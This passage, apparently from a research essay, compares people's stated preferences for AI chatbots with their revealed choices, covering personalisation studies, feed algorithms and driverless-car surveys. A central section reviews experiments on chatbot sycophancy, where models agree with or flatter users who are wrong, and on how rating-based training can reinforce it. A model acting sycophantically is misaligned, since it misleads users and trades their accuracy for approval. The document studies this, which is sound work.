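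Newer evidence suggests that people know their own priorities better than earlier research indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then to report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44.

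About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these participants were excluded. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who saw all their choices and were paid for accuracy. This is evidence that people know more about their own reasons than an observer does.

The results may differ from PRISM's largely because of how people learned about the options. Morris and colleagues showed each home's attributes in a table, so a participant could see at once which home had the better kitchen. A chatbot's reply doesn't come with a score for factuality. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of what influences them when attributes are less explicit. Their participants also described choices they had just made, whereas PRISM's participants rated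 the values before seeing any replies.

### Reasons and requests

After each conversation, PRISM participants also rated how much each value had mattered in choosing their favourite of the first replies. For six of the seven values, the average was lower than the average importance rating from the start of the study. Safety, for example, fell from 80.5 to 72.1, and factuality from 88.7 to 79.4. The seventh, "reflects my values", rose from 54.2 to 67.0.

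People gave their favourite replies an average of 85.1 for safety, the highest score for any value. If most of the competing replies were safe too, safety couldn't help anyone choose between them, so its fall doesn't necessarily mean that people had exaggerated how much they cared about it.

The topics of the conversations may explain the rise for "reflects my values". PRISM asked participants to talk about their values or a controversial subject in about 61% of the conversations, and a chatbot's values matter more in a discussion of abortion than in a request for a recipe. People could also mark a reason as not applicable, which removed some low answers from the average. But even if every "not applicable" had counted as 0, the average would still have been about 59. So people may well have underestimated how much they would care about a chatbot's values once the subject came up.

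These reasons closely followed how well people thought the reply performed on the same value, and had little to do with the features the software measured. A participant who says "I chose this because it was helpful" may be accurately reporting an impression without knowing what in the reply created it. But people gave their reasons and their impressions at the same time, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other.

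Participants' comments about the length of replies were a better guide to their ratings than their stated priorities were. Participants wrote a few words of feedback after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used software to find requests for shorter or longer replies. It found that 7% of participants asked for shorter replies at least once and 24% asked for longer ones. People who more often asked for shorter replies gave fewer points for length in their other conversations. If that trend continued, someone who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations would give no extra points for length. Participants' relative priorities among the seven values did not detectably predict how they treated length.

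The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just explaining scores they had already given. The software missed roughly four in five requests, mostly indirect ones, and about a quarter of what it flagged wasn't a request. The comparison with the survey is also slightly unfair, because people wrote their feedback after reading several replies, and that experience may have helped them as much as the concreteness of the subject. A fairer test would ask people about length and factuality at the same time, before they had seen any replies.

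### How much does it help to know the person?

Personalising a chatbot requires predicting what a particular user will prefer. Chen and colleagues first built a model that treated everyone alike. Given two replies with different scores, it picked the one the participant preferred 65.8% of the time. They tried four ways of adding people's stated priorities, and none detectably improved the predictions. Adding demographics and experience with AI made them worse. Of the personal information they tested, only written feedback from a person's other conversations clearly helped, raising accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about 13 more correct predictions in every 10,000. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

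This doesn't show that people all want the same thing, because they differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, for example. If those differences follow a bell curve, the study's estimates imply that about 9% of people would prefer shorter replies, other things being equal. It was hard to identify these people because a typical participant held only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights twice, from separate halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. Morris and colleagues had used 100 choices per person because their simulations showed they needed that many.

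Other attempts at personalisation have had similar results. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that training models on an individual's preference data gave only marginal gains over training them on everyone's. LiteraryTaste compared what 60 readers said they liked with their choices between 100 pairs of creative texts, and found that the statements were of limited use in modelling the choices.

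### Telling an AI what you want, or showing it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with past choices. In the study, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum of money or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Their bonus could depend on the AI's decisions, which gave them a reason to write carefully. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received only a person's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Each then predicted 13 new choices by the same person.

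| What the AI knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 past choices | 74% |

Past choices and instructions both helped, but past choices helped about 50% more. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions.

What people wrote was a large part of the problem. When Claude wrote instructions based on the same 13 choices, an AI that followed them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants'. Written instructions could therefore hold nearly all the useful information in the choices, but most people's didn't. PRISM's short free-text instructions may have the same problem.

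People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants had to pick one of the two AIs to decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance.

These choices were between lotteries rather than values, and everyone could see the prizes and probabilities that made up each lottery. A preference for an honest or tactful chatbot is harder to observe in a few choices, but it may also be harder to describe. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions about written work, such as which stories won awards and which papers journals or conferences accepted. It compared predictions from written criteria and automatic checks with those from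 a model trained directly on the texts. The criteria and checks captured at least 85% of people's shared preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. AI systems had helped to find those criteria, so an ordinary person's description would probably capture less.

Ellis and Huang also counted a prediction as correct only if it matched what the person went on to choose. If someone wrote "don't let me gamble" and then gambled, an AI that followed the instruction was marked wrong, even if the person would have been glad that it did. When the researchers gave an AI both kinds of information and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A person whose words and choices conflict could therefore get different decisions from different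 companies' models.

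## Do people who ask for truthful AI prefer AI that agrees with them?

In PRISM, 49% of participants asked for truthfulness in their own words. Yet people in several experiments gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side, whether or not they deserved it. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. If people ask for truth but reward sycophancy, a company that trains its models on users' ratings will make the models less like what users say they want. Other experiments have found no preference for extra agreement, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

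### Evidence that people reward agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments about personal conflicts, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that this person was in the wrong, but participants didn't know that. They read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

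Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 8% to 9% more and rated their chances of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each had short conversations about a personal problem with three chatbots, known only as A, B and C. One was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged the user's views. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

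People who chose the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say their favourite gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Many participants may therefore have wanted sympathy rather than an assessment. But in a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people considered understanding and validation much more important from a friend or relative than from an AI, and wanted practical advice about equally from both. People may enjoy a kind of support from chatbots that they don't particularly expect to want from them.

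In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tuned one copy of a Meta Llama model on people's pooled ratings from PRISM and another on the same ratings with adjustments for each person. Returning participants rated the tuned models 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. An AI grader also scored the tuned models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10.

However, participants rewarded specificity, meaning concrete content tailored to the user, more than sycophancy. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity went with 4.88 more rating points, and each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more. Tuning raised specificity by 0.46 points. On these estimates, the extra specificity corresponded to about 2.2 rating points and the extra sycophancy to about 1.1. Training a model on these ratings would make it both more specific and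 more sycophantic.

### Evidence that people don't want more of it

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested demand for extra sycophancy in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much tax someone owed. Before most of the decisions, they talked to one of two versions of a chatbot. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's existing leaning. The other version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning, which raised the figure to 77%.

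On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also chose to talk to the same chatbot again 1.5 percentage points less often. The margin of error on that last figure runs from about 3 points less often to no difference, so the result is weak evidence that participants disliked the extra sycophancy but fairly strong evidence that they didn't like it more. The same questions did detect a preference between models, as participants rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and chose it again over five percentage points more often.

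Sycophancy is also harder to identify in ratings than it sounds, because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account when they examined three large sets of human comparisons between AI responses. An AI grader, which matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, assessed whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. For each dataset, the researchers then calculated

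gap = share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more − share in which it agreed less

In Chatbot Arena, for example, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did in 28.4% of comparisons and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The two agreed equally in the remaining 51.8%. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for all claims and for two kinds of claim.

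| Dataset | Who made the comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they had written the request | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, people favored agreement with valid factual claims more strongly than agreement in general. This suggests that some of the apparent preference for flattery is a preference for correct responses. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred responses that agreed less with invalid moral claims.

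Chatbot Arena is an important exception. Its users showed the strongest preference for agreement in the table when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. They were judging replies to their own questions, as people did in the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, whereas the HH-RLHF workers were role-playing. People may care more about being agreed with when their own conduct is in question. This explanation is tentative because the datasets also differ in their topics and models.

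Training on people's ratings could lead a model to agree with users who are wrong, even if raters mostly approved of agreement with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta point out that a model trained on many valid claims might learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

### How agreeable was the alternative?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The accuracy-first version was told to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

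The researchers tested each version's truthfulness by having a user repeatedly argue for an alternative or incorrect answer. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one version each and rate that version on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the accuracy-first one, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
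|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions scored 53% to 54% on general knowledge questions when nobody argued with them, so the instructions affected how easily the model gave way more than they affected what it knew. People liked the accuracy-first version least and trusted it less than the default. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. The default already agreed with users' stated views at least 70% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral.

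People seem to approve of a chatbot more as it goes from critical to ordinarily agreeable, but not as it becomes more agreeable than that. With only about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small further rise, but Conlon and Schwardmann had a much larger sample and didn't find one either. This explains much of the apparent conflict, because the researchers who found a preference for sycophancy compared it with something less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot.

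*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report of the research, explains that the sycophantic chatbot in the live chats endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. The researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat those actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They had asked participants for ambiguous disputes, so some participants were presumably in the right, and in those cases the sycophantic chatbot gave the fairer verdict. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

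Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot, but they used a second step to remove any validating language from its replies, so it was probably less warm than the chatbots people are used to. Their result shows that most people prefer active support to deliberate neutrality when they discuss a personal problem, but not whether they would prefer the sycophantic chatbot to an ordinary one.

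What people want from AI also depends on the task. A woman who has fallen out with her sister may want comfort, whereas someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve identity or self-image. Their finding about demand may also not apply to those decisions.

### Could people tell which replies were true?

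Naveed and Fain found a 73-point difference in accuracy between the accuracy-first and strongly sycophantic versions on factual questions, but they measured approval in discussions of content moderation, a four-day working week and single-use plastics. Reasonable people disagree about all three, so participants had little chance to see the accuracy-first version get something right or the sycophantic one get it wrong. The results therefore don't show that people prefer falsehood. In a second study, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions, so the accuracy-first version again had no visible advantage for participants to reward.

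Even people who care only about truth may prefer replies that agree with them when they can't check the facts. Suppose a man is 80% sure that a historical event took place in 1912, and he is wrong. One chatbot confirms the date and another corrects it. As far as he can tell, the first has an 80% chance of being right and the second a 20% chance. If he gives 30 points for a true reply and nothing for agreement, he should expect the first reply to deserve 24 points and the second 6. His ratings would look the same as those of someone who wanted to be flattered.

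Now suppose that he also gives 10 points for agreement, a third of what he gives for truth. If *p* is his confidence in his own answer, he will prefer the reply that agrees with him whenever

30*p* + 10 > 30(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above one third. He would have to think himself probably wrong before he preferred the correction. If he knew for certain which reply was true, he would prefer the correction by 20 points. A chatbot can change his mind by giving good evidence, of course, but a short reply may not contain enough of it.

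Participants' comments suggest that some mistook agreement for an honest assessment. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots were described as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. Yet people can recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire draws attention to it, though they may not know whether the chatbot is wrong. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' average sycophancy rating for highly sycophantic chatbots was higher than about 99% of their ratings for the others, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

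Some people know that a chatbot is sycophantic and like it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings in about 10% of users' discussions of sycophancy and serious concerns in about 9.5%. People who discuss chatbots online aren't typical of the public, so these figures can't show how common either view is more widely.

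*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how people respond to a chatbot when they know it is sycophantic. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic chatbot, and some saw a banner saying that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong". Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less, considered it less objective and were less keen to return to it (by 0.15 standard deviations). But they felt just as well understood, and the banner didn't clearly change how sure they were that they had been right.

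Part of the chatbot's appeal therefore seems to depend on people taking its agreement at face value. The drop was small, but the banner only warned people that the chatbot could be wrong about them. A participant could believe the warning and still think the chatbot had judged her own case correctly.

Tone also makes the ratings harder to interpret. A chatbot that corrects people may also sound colder, and Naveed and Fain say they couldn't separate the two. The accuracy-first version trailed the default by more on respectfulness than on satisfaction or trust, which suggests that its manner was part of the problem. But in one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement. A warmer style had little effect on most ratings, while agreement raised them, so friendlier wording alone may not make people happy to hear that they behaved badly.

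### How to test for a preference for falsehood

To show that people prefer falsehood, researchers would have to tell them which of two equally warm chatbots was less accurate and see whether they still chose it. No published study appears to have done this, or to have checked whether people who ask for truthfulness reward sycophancy less than others do.

Researchers could first ask people to describe the chatbot they want, without mentioning truthfulness. A few weeks later, the same people would answer 20 factual questions and see replies from two chatbots. Both would confirm correct answers. When a participant was wrong, one chatbot would correct the mistake and the other would endorse it. The replies would be equally long, and both chatbots would be friendly for a random half of participants and matter-of-fact for the rest.

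Before choosing, another random half would see a scorecard with sources they could check. It might show that one chatbot was right 19 times out of 20 and the other 11 times. Everyone would then pick a chatbot to use for the next two weeks, and the researchers would give them the one they picked.

Suppose 55% of people choose the agreeable chatbot when they don't see the scorecard and 15% choose it when they do. Most of its popularity would then have come from people not knowing how often it was wrong. If 45% still chose it after seeing the scorecard, many people would be knowingly giving up accuracy for agreement. Detecting even a ten-point drop would take about 390 people who see the scorecard and 390 who don't. Among people who see the scorecard, detecting a ten-point difference between those who had asked for truthfulness and those who hadn't would also take about 390 of each.

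Some people might ignore or distrust the scorecard. To allow for this, the researchers could ask another group to choose between two chatbots that differed in accuracy but had never seen the participants' answers, and so could not flatter them. If 8% picked the less accurate chatbot, about 8 of the 45 points in the main comparison would probably have nothing to do with agreement. The researchers could also vary the scores to find out whether people who accept one extra mistake in 20 for the sake of agreement would accept eight.

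Factual questions may not tempt people enough to choose a chatbot that agrees with them, since few people are proud of their quiz answers. The experiment should also include something personal, such as feedback on a job application that several recruiters have already scored. One chatbot would kindly report the recruiters' main criticisms, and the other would praise the application regardless. Participants would choose a chatbot separately for each kind of task, because someone may want strict accuracy about her taxes but accept less of it about her poems.

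## When answers and choices disagree, which should count?

Suppose a woman asks for a truthful chatbot, sees proof that one of two chatbots often agrees with her when she is wrong, and picks that one anyway. An experiment could show that her answer and her choice conflict, but not which of them a company should follow. Some people would follow her choice, because people spend money or time on their choices but not on their answers. Others would follow her answer, because it may express a goal she has trouble living up to. Someone could also think neither should count for much until she has learned about the issue and thought it over.

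### The case for following choices

People can rate accuracy at 95 out of 100 without giving anything up. If someone pays $20 a month for a blunt chatbot when a friendlier one is free, her choice is better evidence that she values bluntness than a high rating would be. Choices can also contain information that people find hard to put into words, which may be why people's past choices predicted their decisions about lotteries better than their own written instructions did. A company that overrules its customers' choices because of their earlier survey answers is treating adults as if they couldn't run their own lives.

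This argument is weaker for ratings from paid studies than for repeated choices with real consequences, such as whether to keep a subscription.

Even a costly choice needs interpreting. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that AI researchers usually assume people pick better options more often than worse ones, with some random error. For a choice between replies A and B, the most common version of this assumption is

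P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*))

where *d* is how much better A is for the person and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If she picks the warmer reply 73% of the time, β*d* is about 1. She might care a lot about warmth and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. If β were negative, she would tend to pick whatever was worse for her, and the same 73% would mean that she was better off with the colder reply. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone can't rule this out, even if researchers favour simpler explanations. Few people always choose against their own interests, of course, but we know this partly because we can ask them what they want.

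### Two selves and one user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she is hoping he will move it out of reach. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be kind.

Their model treats a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Each item on a platform is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, who gives up *W*, the value of whatever she could be doing instead. After each item, she wants to continue with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on regardless, with probability *p* each time. On average,

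items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each equation covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she views after she would rather have stopped. She doesn't visit if the expected net benefit is negative.

Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the same arithmetic can describe a conversation with a chatbot. In this invented example, a user values each reply she wants at 2 and the time it takes at 1.

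| Version of the chatbot | *q* | *p* | Replies read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |

A company that counted only replies would see them rise from five to nine in both new versions, although one version nearly doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. If the company made the chatbot even harder to put down, use would keep rising until *p* passed 5/6. The net benefit would then turn negative, and she would quit.

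More use can also be partly good and partly bad. Suppose gripping replies are also more enjoyable, so each reply she wants is worth 2 + *p*. With *q* at 4/5, her benefit rises from 5 when *p* is 0 to 6.5 when *p* is 0.5, then falls to 0.5 when *p* is 0.9. A company would need some other evidence, such as asking users later whether the time was well spent, to know whether making replies more gripping would help or hurt them.

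In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. But a man who says in a survey that he should talk to his chatbot less may be repeating what his friends think, and may not regret the evenings he spends with it. In that case his answer is a less reliable guide than his behavior, just as a claim of weekly churchgoing can be.

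### What feeds promote and what users say they want

The best evidence on this conflict comes from social media, where companies have long ranked posts by predicting what users will react to. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's ranking algorithm on 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

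The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants said they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18), though they liked its selection as a whole very slightly more (by 0.06). In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site. It therefore seems to have held people's attention partly with political tweets they would rather not have seen.

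Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on people's statements would look like, by ranking each person's 20 or so tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may sincerely want a one-sided feed, so relying on their statements can correct for impulse and still leave them with one. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. With only 20 or so tweets per person, the study can't show what a full-sized feed based on statements would look like.

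A later study suggests that some choices agree with people's statements much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values in autumn 2024 and compared each person's ranking of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, with the values expressed in posts. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts, so the algorithm tended to favour values that people ranked lower. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

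Likes and reposts also matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values. People may reply to posts because they object to them. X's published code could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post might lead the algorithm to show more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their data on individual reactions covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

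Following an account and posting an angry reply are both choices, but the first usually takes more thought. Chatbot developers could similarly give more weight to a setting that a user has deliberately changed than to how long she stays in a conversation. This would help when users ask for truth but reward flattery, since a user could turn on blunt feedback while calm and leave it on when she is upset.

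### Wanting one rule for everyone and another for yourself

An answer and a choice can also differ without either being a mistake. The best-known example comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a relative and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to buy a car that minimised deaths (median 19) and one that protected its passengers (median 50). People also said they would be less likely to buy a car that the law required to minimise deaths (median 21) than an unregulated one (median 59).

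A person could give all these answers without being inconsistent or hypocritical. Suppose she will be in such an accident and is equally likely to be the passenger or any of the ten pedestrians. Her chance of dying is 1 in 11 if every car minimises deaths and 10 in 11 if every car protects its passenger, so she should want every car to minimise deaths. But her own car's setting affects her mostly when she is inside it, so whatever other cars do, she is safer if hers protects her.

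Later studies found the same kind of conflict, but usually a smaller one. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. In the UK, 55% said all cars should save the most lives, and 46% would choose that setting for a car they were buying. In Japan, most people wanted cars to protect pedestrians, both as a general rule (55%) and in their own car (57%). When British participants imagined that a young relative would often ride with them, however, the share who wanted a car that protected its occupants rose from 23% to 57%.

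*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) found that 56% of 460 people in China would design a car to minimise deaths, but 44% would buy one. Only 42% would buy a car that always put its owner first, while 77% would buy one that protected its owner when the owner was at risk and otherwise saved the larger number of pedestrians. Participants always saw this compromise last, which may have made it look better by comparison.

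The smaller gaps could reflect differences between countries, samples or questions. Takaguchi and colleagues also found that making any rule compulsory, even one that protected the occupants, made people less willing to buy a driverless car. So some of the resistance to regulation in the American surveys may have come from a dislike of having no choice, or just from thinking about crashes. Nobody in any of these studies bought a car, so the researchers were comparing two stated preferences, one about what is right and one about what people would do.

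The same conflict can arise with chatbots. A student may want a chatbot that will write her essay and also want a rule that stops chatbots from writing anyone's essays, because her degree will be worth less if everyone cheats. Her use of the chatbot would reveal only the first wish. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that can produce copyrighted stories, which most users might say they would enjoy. A company could use that answer to learn what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should produce the stories, since the people who wrote them have a claim too. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its own study, which captured individual preferences but not their wider social effects. Averaging what people want for themselves with what they want for everyone would produce a number that measures neither.

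### Using AI without approving of it

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows why the number of people who use a company's products is weak evidence of public approval, though companies sometimes cite it. In the February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, but only 16% thought AI would have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Even if everyone in that 16% used chatbots, about two thirds of users would not expect a positive effect. Many of them may have been undecided, since 31% of adults expected equally good and bad effects and 13% weren't sure.

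Young people are the clearest example of answers and choices disagreeing. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, yet Pew Research Center found that 48% of them expected AI to harm society and 14% expected it to do good.

People can reasonably use something they wish didn't exist. A designer who thinks AI will ruin her profession doesn't save it by refusing to use AI, and she may lose work to people who do. Some of the 38% of employed adults who use chatbots for work may have little choice. Others may find chatbots useful for looking things up, the most common use, without having thought about what AI will do to society. People were also somewhat more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

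People's choice of chatbot is also weak evidence of which values they want it to have. In the same survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude, but this doesn't show that Americans prefer OpenAI's Model Spec to Anthropic's constitution. Few users are likely to have read either document, and they choose a whole product, including its price, features and familiar name. To learn whether people approved of a particular rule, a company would have to offer versions of the same chatbot that differed only in that rule, and tell users how they differed.

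### What would people want after thinking about it?

Suppose a man wants a chatbot to refuse all medical questions because he believes it gets most of them wrong. Checking its real error rate might change his mind, and he would probably be glad to know it. This is the main argument for counting only informed views. It applies to choices as much as to survey answers, since the same belief may lead him to avoid the chatbot.

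Deliberative polls, such as Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, measure how people's views change after study and discussion. In an invented example, support for refusing all medical questions falls from 60% to 45% among those who take part, and from 60% to 56% in a similar group that only answers the two polls. The difference suggests that deliberation reduced support by 11 percentage points. To check whether slanted briefing material caused the drop, researchers could give some groups a briefing by the industry's critics and others a briefing by its supporters. If support ended up near 45% with either briefing, the result would be much more convincing.

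Choosing the better-informed view can't settle every conflict between a person's earlier and later views. Tan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a better guide than uninformed ones, but point out that people's values can change without their learning anything. Suppose a lonely man spends a year with a companion chatbot and stops wanting to spend time with people. He may have known all the relevant facts throughout. If the chatbot's developer follows his current preferences, it has a reason to build chatbots that change people like this, because people who want less are easier to satisfy. If it follows his earlier preferences, it overrides what he wants now.

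Another kind of reflection takes information away. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Because they can't favour themselves, they have to judge each principle on general grounds, much like someone who doesn't know whether she will be the passenger or a pedestrian. This method works less well for disagreements that don't come from self-interest. Two people who knew nothing about their own circumstances could still disagree about whether a kind lie is ever better than a painful truth.

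A survey from before ChatGPT came out gives some evidence on whether the public would accept an AI that acted on reflective values instead of current ones. Researchers asked 1,000 Americans how three imaginary, very capable AI systems (a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot) should get their instructions. Across the three, the most popular instruction was to think about many possible outcomes and do whatever the AI believed would be best for society. Asking a wide range of people came next, roughly level with doing what users would do if they had a very long time to think. Following users' own values ranked below these, and letting the company decide came last. Following users' values did well for the assistant but badly for the government adviser, which fits the idea that people want different things for themselves and for everyone.

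This result is itself a stated preference, and an easy one to express. Hardly anyone opposes the best outcome for society, and each respondent could imagine the AI agreeing with them about what that outcome was. Related surveys support this suspicion. Participants considered several ways of resolving moral disagreements, including democracy, expert debate and long reflection, and on average they expected every one to lead to the view they already held. A better test would be to ask people whether they would still want the AI to act on a conclusion they disliked, if it had reached that conclusion after much reflection.

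### Should AI aim to satisfy preferences at all?

Suppose a man wants a chatbot to help him humiliate a colleague. He says so openly, would pay for the help, and still wants it after a week's thought. His preference passes every test so far, but a good chatbot should still refuse. Tan and colleagues argue that cases like this show that it is a mistake to treat preferences as the target for AI. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, which can be good or bad, so having a preference isn't enough to make it acceptable.

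Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role. A good assistant, for example, admits when it is unsure what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to her, puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request when they conflict, and doesn't harm other people on her behalf. They think that much of the training that developers describe as satisfying preferences already works this way. Developers often ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, which is different from asking what they would personally enjoy. On this view, a rater who gives a flattering falsehood top marks for truthfulness has applied the standard badly rather than revealed a hidden wish for flattery, so the developer should correct for his mistake instead of training the model to repeat it.

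The best-known formal argument for satisfying preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI's, follow the usual axioms of rational choice, so that a single number *U* can measure how good an outcome is for each of them. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its preferences must be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

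*U*(AI) = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *wₙUₙ*

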